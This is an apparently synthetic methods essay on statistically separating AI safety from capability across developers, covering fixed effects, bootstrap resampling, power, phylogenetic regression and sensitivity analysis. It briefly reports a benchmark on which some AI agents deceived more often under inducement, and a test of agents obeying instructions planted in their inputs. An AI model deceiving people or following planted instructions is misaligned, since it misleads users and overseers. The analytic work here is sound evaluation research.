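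The reason is that capability rises by exactly 1 point a quarter at every developer, while safety falls by 5. The fall could come from capability, from something that changed with time, or from both:

| Effect of one point of capability | Effect of one quarter | Total change per release |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 |
| +3 | −8 | −5 |

These explanations fit the nine scores equally well. More developers on the same schedule wouldn't help, however many there were.

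Dropping the developer constants and keeping only those for the quarters makes the calculation possible but gives a worse answer. In the first quarter, the models have capabilities of 1, 4 and 7 and safety scores of 50, 65 and 80, so the slope is +5, as it is in the other quarters. Controlling for date alone removes the within-developer comparison and leaves the confounded comparison between developers, so the estimate is further from −5 than the pooled +4.

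Real developers don't advance in perfect step, so software will usually produce a slope estimate, but it may depend on very little variation. If C's last model had a capability of 10 instead of 9, only about 5% of the variation in capability within developers would remain after controlling for quarter. An error of 1 point in that model's safety score would then change the slope by a full point, compared with about 0.2 with developer constants alone.

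Analysts can recover some variation by using longer periods or a linear trend for date. Mertens and colleagues, for example, could include both developers and release periods because each period was long and each company's models used very different amounts of compute within a period. Kauk let the log-odds change by a constant amount each year. But each approach adds an assumption, either that nothing important changes within a period or that the trend is linear.

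Size ladders avoid the difficulty. Suppose each developer instead releases its three models on one day. All of A's models then have the same date, so date can't explain why their safety differs, and the constant for A already includes any effect of the date. The models still differ in capability, and the slope is −5 again. This holds even if B and C release their ladders months later. A developer with several ladders needs a separate constant for each, so that the regression compares only models released on the same day.

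As with any ladder, this slope covers only capability gained through size, and only if every size had the same safety training.

### Partial correlation and matching

Some researchers control for capability instead of the developer. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after removing what a third one predicts. For two safety tests, with *r*₁₂ for the correlation between them and *r*₁c and *r*₂c for their correlations with capability, it is

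(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c × *r*₂c) / √((1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²))

The wish to know whether two tests share anything beyond capability is reasonable, but this formula leaves differences between developers untouched. Give the nine models a second safety test that measures only effort, so that all of A's models score 1, all of B's score 2 and all of C's score 3. Its correlation with the original safety scores is 0.949, and its correlation with capability happens to be 0.949 too. The partial correlation is

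(0.949 − 0.80 × 0.949) / √(0.36 × 0.10) = 1.00

The two tests agree perfectly after controlling for capability. But nobody could use the new test to choose between two of A's models, because it gives them the same score.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* uses partial rank correlations to compare AgentHarm with resistance to jailbreaks. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, the correlation is +0.72 across 19 models. The paper treats this as agreement between two measures of harmful compliance rather than as evidence of general safety. The correlation could still come mostly from developers that train their models to refuse both kinds of request. Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the developers and got an interval from +0.17 to +0.97, which shows how much the result depends on which developers are in the panel. Resampling doesn't remove the developers' influence, which would also require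 subtracting each developer's average.

Matching holds capability fixed more directly, by pairing models of similar capability from different developers and comparing their safety. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, Claude models deceived more often than GPT models of similar coding capability when the test induced deception. The inducement also raised the Claude models' deception rate by more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates despite different capability scores.

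The paper reasonably concludes that capability alone can't explain how much models deceive. But comparing two models with the same coding score gives little evidence about which other difference is responsible, because they can also differ in release date, safety training and other skills that help an agent deceive. The direction of the capability trend also varied with the task. More capable models generally deceived less under inducement when using tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more when coding.

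Matching works only where developers' capabilities overlap, and in the nine-model example they don't. The closest models from A and B have capabilities of 3 and 4 and safety scores of 40 and 65. This 25-point gap slightly understates the 30-point difference at equal capability, because B's model is 1 point more capable. A's and C's closest models are 4 points apart in capability, so a careful researcher would refuse to match them. A fixed-effects regression would still estimate that C is 60 points safer than A at equal capability, but it does so by extending each developer's line into a range where that developer has no models. The data can't show whether the lines stay straight there.

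### Controls that make the estimate worse

If safety effort were public, whether to add it to the regression would depend on what caused the effort. In the earlier example, a company's policy of matching effort to capability turns a direct effect of −2 into an overall effect of +1. A regression that holds effort fixed leaves out the part of the effect that works through safety training, so at best it estimates the direct effect of −2.

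It may not find even that. Suppose that some models turn out to be unusually troublesome in testing, regardless of their capability. Each point of trouble lowers safety by 4 points and leads the company to add a point of effort:

effort = capability + trouble

safety = −2 × capability + 3 × effort − 4 × trouble

A regression of safety on capability alone gives +1, the correct overall effect. Now add effort. The analyst has no data on trouble, but trouble always equals effort minus capability, so the regression will fit

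safety = 2 × capability − effort

This makes the direct effect of capability appear to be +2 instead of −2 and makes safety effort appear harmful. Among models that received equal effort, the more capable ones had less trouble, and the regression attributes this difference to capability. Even perfect records of every developer's safety spending would not correct this error without records of the reasons for that spending.

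Controlling for a consequence of both traits can create a false relationship, just as a release rule that selects on both can. Suppose that capability and safety are unrelated and that users like both:

popularity = capability + safety + noise

Suppose capability, safety and noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. Regressing safety on capability correctly gives a slope of zero. Adding popularity as a second predictor changes the slope on capability to −0.5.

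User numbers and user ratings are obvious examples of controls that can be consequences of both capability and safety, but others are easier to miss. Kauk controlled for whether a model's weights were open and found no association with the stated risk. That control would need more thought in a study of a safety trait. A developer may keep a model's weights private because the model is both highly capable and hard to make safe, and openness would then be a consequence of both traits being studied.

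### Choosing a method

The right control depends on the question, and the nine models give a different answer to most of them.

| Question | Method | Nine-model result | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How safe is a released model likely to be, if we know only its capability? | Pooled regression | +4 per point | Using the line for models outside the set |
| How does safety change with capability among one developer's models? | Developer fixed effects | −5 per point | Effort and release dates that vary within the developer |
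| Do more capable developers also make safer models? | The between part of the within-between model | +5 per point | Reading the slope as an effect of capability |
| Do developers have different trends? | Separate or random slopes | −5 at each developer | Slopes based on very few models |
| How does capability affect safety, apart from release date? | A separate constant for each size ladder | −5 per point, if each developer's models form one ladder | Extra safety training for some sizes |
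| How do developers compare at equal capability? | Matching, or the constants from fixed effects | 30 points between A and B, and between B and C | Skills that the capability score misses, and developers that don't overlap |
| Do two safety tests agree beyond what capability predicts? | Partial correlation | +1 with the test that measures only effort | Differences between developers |

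## Few developers, shared ancestry and unmeasured safety effort

Developer fixed effects give the right slope for the nine models because the example's scores contain no errors, its developers have nothing in common, and each developer puts the same safety effort into all its models. Real comparisons lack these advantages and usually cover only about ten developers.

### Resampling whole developers

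Standard regression software treats each model as an independent observation. On that assumption, the pooled slope of +4 has a 95% confidence interval of +1.3 to +6.7. But models from one company share staff, data and sometimes weights, so nine models from three companies usually provide less information than nine from separate companies.

The cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole developers. The analyst draws developers at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original, and includes all of their models. Some developers appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the slope, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval.

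The leave-one-developer-out check is simpler. It removes each developer in turn and repeats the analysis.

| Developer left out | Pooled slope | Fixed-effects slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.0 | −5 |
| A | +2.7 | −5 |
| B | +4.3 | −5 |
| C | +2.7 | −5 |

The pooled slope stays positive throughout, which shows only that no single developer produces the result. The check can't detect confounding that affects all the developers, and +4 is still the wrong estimate of capability's effect on safety.

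The cluster jackknife uses the same recalculated slopes to compute a confidence interval. We square each slope's distance from +4, add the squares, multiply by (*G* − 1)/*G*, where *G* is the number of developers, and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 1.5. With only three developers, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of +4, from −2.5 to +10.5, and now includes zero.

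Both methods work poorly with only about ten developers. A bootstrap draw from ten omits any given developer 35% of the time. If only two of the ten follow some practice, about one draw in nine contains neither, so the analyst can't estimate the practice's effect from that draw. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes this failure in economics and warns that discarding such draws can bias the result. Even for a simple average over ten developers, the bootstrap interval is about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time.

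Leave-one-out results can look more stable than they are. Suppose we average ten developers' slopes and remove one that lies two standard deviations from the average. The average moves by only 0.22 standard deviations, while its 95% interval extends 0.72 standard deviations either side. Removing one developer can also change a result substantially. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of +0.02 between AgentHarm and a test of recognising unsafe behaviour in transcripts, but the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which of the eight developers was removed.

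Uneven groups make the problem worse. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that conventional inference can be unreliable when groups are few or very different, as in a panel with eight OpenAI models and one from Cohere. In simulations reported in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb found that jackknife-based methods and improved bootstraps can be much more reliable in such cases. These methods give confidence intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but they can't make the intervals narrow.

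### How many models a study would need

If capability and safety had a correlation of 0.3 within every developer, how many models would a study need for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level?

The calculation uses Fisher's transformation of a correlation *r*, which makes its sampling error nearly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

For a correlation of *r* = 0.3, Fisher's *z* is 0.310. After we subtract each developer's average, the standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*N* − *k* − 2), with *N* models from *k* developers. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation requires *z* to be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80%), so *N* − *k* − 2 must be at least (2.80/0.310)², or about 82. With four models from each developer, *N* = 4*k*, so 3*k* − 2 must reach 82, which takes 28 developers and 112 models.

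| Models per developer | Developers needed | Total models | Power if developers' correlations vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 168 | 74% |
| 4 | 28 | 112 | 64% |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 49% |

Larger groups look efficient because estimating each developer's average uses up one observation, but this calculation assumes that every developer has the same correlation. In the last column, the true correlations instead vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the *z* scale. Power then falls most in the design with the fewest developers, because eight models from one company don't show what other companies' models are like.

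The calculation also assumes a straight-line relation, roughly normal scores with a similar spread at each developer, no measurement error, and models that are independent once we subtract their developer's average. The independence assumption fails when a developer builds each model from the one before.

Existing studies are far smaller. The six developers that Wang and colleagues analysed separately contributed 30 models. By the same formula, a panel of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a common correlation only if it is at least 0.54, and about a 31% chance if it is 0.3. Small panels also produce strong but false correlations. In an early set of seven models from the same audit, two of the safety tests had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. That correlation became the +0.02 above once the panel reached 18 models, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets of the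 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Errors, narrow ranges and ceilings

Random error in the capability score shrinks the within-developer slope more than the pooled one. Each estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that comes from real differences. With an error variance of 1, the reliability of the nine models' scores is 6/12 within developers and 60/68 across the whole set.

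Real benchmarks have the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' panel, GPQA has so few questions that a typical model's score has a standard error of 3.3 points. Scores across all the models have a standard deviation of 18.2 points, so this error makes up 3% of the variance. But if one company's models had a standard deviation of 5 points, the same error would make up 44% of their variance, and the estimated slope within that company would shrink by nearly half.

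Random error in the safety score leaves the slope unbiased but weakens the correlation. If both scores had a reliability of 0.7 within developers, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21. The study with four models per developer would then need 59 developers (236 models) instead of 28 (112 models).

Some errors are systematic. A developer that trains on benchmark questions may raise all its models' capability scores by a similar amount, which distorts comparisons between developers but cancels out in comparisons within one. Unusable answers cause a different problem on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. Some models often fail to produce an answer that the scorer can interpret. Here are Meta's three models in the audit, from least to most capable.

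| Model | Usable answers | Robustness if unusable answers count as safe | Robustness if they count as successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 208 of 300 | 55.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 253 of 300 | 42.0% | 26.3% |

Safety falls with capability under one scoring rule and rises under the other. If we count only usable answers, there is almost no trend (31.9%, 35.1% and 31.2%). We cannot determine which direction is correct by adjusting for developer.

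A narrow range of capability also weakens a correlation, even when scores have no measurement error. If capability and safety have a correlation of 0.6 over a wide range, halving the spread of capability reduces it to about 0.35 but leaves the slope unchanged. One developer's models usually cover less of the range than a whole panel, so a weaker correlation within a developer isn't necessarily a sign of confounding. Comparing slopes instead of correlations avoids this problem.

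Ceilings also change the slope. Suppose a safety test can't distinguish scores above 70. Developer C's models, which would otherwise score 80, 75 and 70, would all score 70. C's slope would become zero, which would remove the strict reversal and shrink the fixed-effects slope from −5 to −3.3. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Averaging over three templates left no model at the ceiling and raised the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to 0.72. The safest developers reach a ceiling first, so ceilings tend to hide trends at the companies that put the most effort into safety.

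### Relatives at different companies

Fixed effects treat developers as unrelated, but companies often build on each other's work. Several groups may train the same open base model, as three did with Qwen-32B-instruct in the safety-tax experiments. A company can also distil another's model or train on the same text.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an organisation's name predicts whether two models are related. The study covered 305 open models from 153 organisations and used 83 related pairs from the family records on Hugging Face and 83 random pairs. A rule that called two models related whenever they came from the same organisation found only 33% of the related pairs, because the rest came from different organisations. About a quarter of the pairs that the rule called related were not recorded as related.

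Those figures come from a platform where thousands of small groups adapt other people's models. Developer labels are probably a better guide to lineage for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own base models. Still, a panel that includes many open models can contain more developers than independent lineages.

Models with shared ancestry can also share safety traits. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored models' attention heads (components that determine which parts of the text affect the next word) by how closely they relate to truthful use of the supplied text. Vicuna-7B's scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with those of the LLaVA models built from it, but at 0.04 to 0.08 with those of the unrelated Mistral-7B. These correlations describe the models' internal structure and do not measure how truthfully the models answer.

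Traits may also pass between models through training data alone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites research in which models acquired behavioural traits from another model's text, although the text did not openly express them. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies chains of models trained on each other's outputs, cites a finding that this effect disappears when training updates all of the student model's weights. Merging also complicates ancestry, because a merged model has several parents and may combine their safety properties.

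### Borrowing a method from biology

Biologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. If forty species share two traits because they all inherited them from one ancestor, they may amount to a single observation. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Lineages change independently after they split, so each split in the family tree supplies one independent comparison, or contrast.

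This example uses the weakest and strongest models from each of A and B. It assumes that each pair descends from one ancestor, that the two ancestors share an older one, and that every branch of the tree has length 1.

| Contrast | Capability difference | Safety difference | Divide both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's two models | 2 | −10 | √2 |
| B's two models | 2 | −10 | √2 |
| The ancestors of A's and B's models | 3 | +15 | √3 |

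We estimate each ancestor's scores as the average of its descendants'. Differences tend to grow with the length of separate evolution, so we divide each one by the square root of that length. The length is 2 for each pair of models. For the ancestors it is 3, because averaging two descendants adds an uncertainty of 0.5 to each ancestor's branch. A line through zero then has a slope of

(−10 − 10 + 15)/(2 + 2 + 3) = −0.71

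An ordinary line through the four models has a slope of +1.92, while the slope within each pair is −5. The contrasts move the estimate towards −5 but don't reach it, because they still include the confounded comparison between A and B.

Phylogenetic regression generalises this method. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), which applies it to languages, explains that it allows other assumptions about how traits change and works with an incomplete tree. The regression treats close relatives as having similar residuals and gives them less combined weight. If each developer's models in the nine-model example share the first half of their history, the slope is +1.92, which matches the previous figure by coincidence. Random intercepts give the same slope when the developer and residual variances are equal, because the two methods' assumptions are then identical.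 Phylogenetic regression corrects for counting relatives as independent, but it doesn't remove the influence of safety effort that rises with capability, so an analyst would still need to add each developer's average capability to the model.

Correcting for shared ancestry can greatly change a result. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* compares genome size with the product of population size and mutation rate in 29 organisms. Ordinary regression gave an R² of 0.64, while phylogenetic regression gave between 0.00 and 0.09. Under a different model of evolution, the R² returned to 0.61 or more for some choices of branch length. Those versions fitted the data no better than ordinary regression, and the versions that did fit better had an R² of 0.04. This favours the weak relationship, but the result depends heavily on the assumed tree.

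*Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods* lists three major assumptions of Felsenstein's method: that the tree, the branch lengths and the account of how traits change are all correct. AI models fit all three poorly. A company can change a model's refusals in a week of training, unlike the slow random drift the method assumes. Merging and distillation also rejoin lineages, which a tree cannot represent. Morley, Lehmberg and Kong (2026), in *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios*, simulated traits on 1,000 family networks with one to three such joins, then analysed the traits as if the networks were trees. The errors were largest when lineages had joined often or recently, traits changed fast, and some hybrids fell outside the range of both parents. The study tested estimates of ancestral traits and rates of change,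 not correlations between traits, so its warning for AI is indirect.

*Computational Typology* (2025) notes that when linguists compare languages, a random intercept for each language family ignores the structure within families, while phylogenetic methods can't span families with no demonstrable common ancestor. The same difficulty applies to AI models, because models that two companies trained from scratch have no common ancestor, even if they learned from much the same web pages.

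### Family trees of language models

These methods require a family tree of the models, which developers often don't publish. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) infer one from the models' outputs in *PhyloLM*. They give each model the same 128 unfinished passages, sample 32 continuations of each, and compare the first four characters. The more often two models' continuations match, the smaller the distance between them, and a standard algorithm from genetics builds a tree from these distances.

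Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented history exactly. They also used the distances to predict benchmark scores, training on all families but one and testing on the one left out. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68 across six benchmarks, and 0.64 within families. One of the six was TruthfulQA, which is the closest such work has come to a safety trait. But they predicted scores from a model's relatives and did not test whether capability and safety are still related after allowing for ancestry.

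PhyloLM places every model at the tip of a branch, even though Mistral 7B is the ancestor of other models in the set. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) instead infers which model came from which. It relies on the finding that a model keeps its parent's close fit to the examples the parent was trained on. This requires the probabilities that models assign to given text, which are hard to get for many closed models. Wu and colleagues' method requires only written answers. It separated related from unrelated pairs with about 92% accuracy, although random pairs are probably easier to tell apart than two models that learned from similar data.

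No published study seems to have used a tree of this kind when regressing a safety trait on capability. The open models in *Safetywashing* would be a natural place to start, because their scores are public and researchers can run the models. The tree would be uncertain, but researchers could repeat the analysis on many likely trees, as *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) did with 1,000 trees in a study of Australian languages.

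### Stand-ins for safety effort

A better family tree would still leave safety effort unmeasured. Outsiders can only use proxies, and each has serious faults.

| Proxy | Why it might track effort | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety indices | They grade companies' policies and practices | One grade covers all of a company's models, and the grade may reward good publicity |
| Safety staff | People do the work | Job titles vary, and headcount doesn't show which model people worked on |
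| Testing disclosures | System cards describe tests of particular models | They measure what a company publishes, not how much work it did |

An index such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can help explain differences between companies, but it can't improve a fixed-effects estimate because that estimate already removes anything constant within a company. If an index also counts results on safety benchmarks, controlling for it partly controls for the outcome.

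Disclosures vary between one company's models, which makes them more useful in principle. But companies may test a model more because it is more capable, or because early tests went badly. Controlling for the amount of testing could then introduce the same bias that unrecorded trouble caused in the regression example.

Even a good proxy for effort may remove little confounding. Suppose we add an effort measure with random error to the pooled regression for the nine models.

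| Reliability of the effort measure | Expected slope on capability |
|---|---|
| No measure | +4.0 |
| 80% | +1.4 |
| 90% | −0.3 |
| 95% | −1.9 |
| 100% | −5.0 |

Even if the proxy for effort has a reliability of 80%, which most social scientists would accept, the slope still has the wrong sign. Effort and capability have a correlation of 0.95 in the example, so capability still stands in for the part of effort that the proxy misses.

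### How strong an omitted cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis accepts that effort is unmeasured and calculates how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a widely used version in 2020. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out their formula, which for a pooled regression of safety on capability is

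size of bias = √(*R*²ₛ × *R*²꜀ / (1 − *R*²꜀)) × (residual spread of safety / spread of capability)

Here *R*²꜀ is the share of the variation in capability that the omitted cause explains, and *R*²ₛ is the share of the variation in safety that it explains after we account for capability. Both lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst can discuss them without choosing a unit for effort.

In the nine-model example, effort explains 90% of the variation in capability and all of the remaining variation in safety, so the square root is √(1 × 0.9/0.1) = 3. The ratio of spreads is also 3, so the bias is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the gap between −5 and +4.

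Cinelli and Hazlett summarise a result's sensitivity with a robustness value, which is the strength at which an omitted cause that explains equal shares of both would reduce the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²), where *f*² = *R*²/(1 − *R*²)

and *R*² is the squared correlation between capability and safety. For the nine models it is 71%. That sounds reassuring, but effort exceeds it on both counts and reverses the sign. For the UK AI Security Institute's R² of 0.097 between capability and robustness to attacks, the value is 28%. Developer differences could plausibly be that strong. They accounted for about 40% of the variation in capability ranks in the *Safetywashing* chat panel, and for 67% of the variation in jailbreak safety left after adjusting for capability in Wang and colleagues' panel, although these are different sets of models.

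In the method's extreme case, the omitted cause explains all the remaining variation in safety. To remove the result, it must then explain a share of the variation in capability at least equal to the pooled R². A cause that is constant within each company can't explain more than the between-developer share. The comparison that ruled out a Simpson's reversal for MT-Bench therefore also shows that no company-wide cause could account for all of MT-Bench's correlation with capability. This limit doesn't apply to safety effort that varies between a company's models.

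Strezhnev shows that the usual calculation of the robustness value can be too pessimistic when the supposed cause is the same for everyone in a group. In a study of how counties' exposure to rising seas affects residents' attitudes to climate policy, only 32% of the unexplained variation in attitudes lay between counties. A county-level cause can't explain the rest, and allowing for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. The correction would suit a study of whether a company's safety policy affects its models, but it doesn't apply directly to capability, which varies within companies.

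An analyst still has to judge whether 28% is a lot. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to compare the omitted cause with a measured one, for example by asking whether effort could matter twice as much as release date. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that such a comparison can be defined in many ways, which lead to different robustness checks. It adds that data alone can't even refute the claim that the bias is zero. An analyst who knows little about how companies divide their budgets will therefore struggle to interpret a robustness value.
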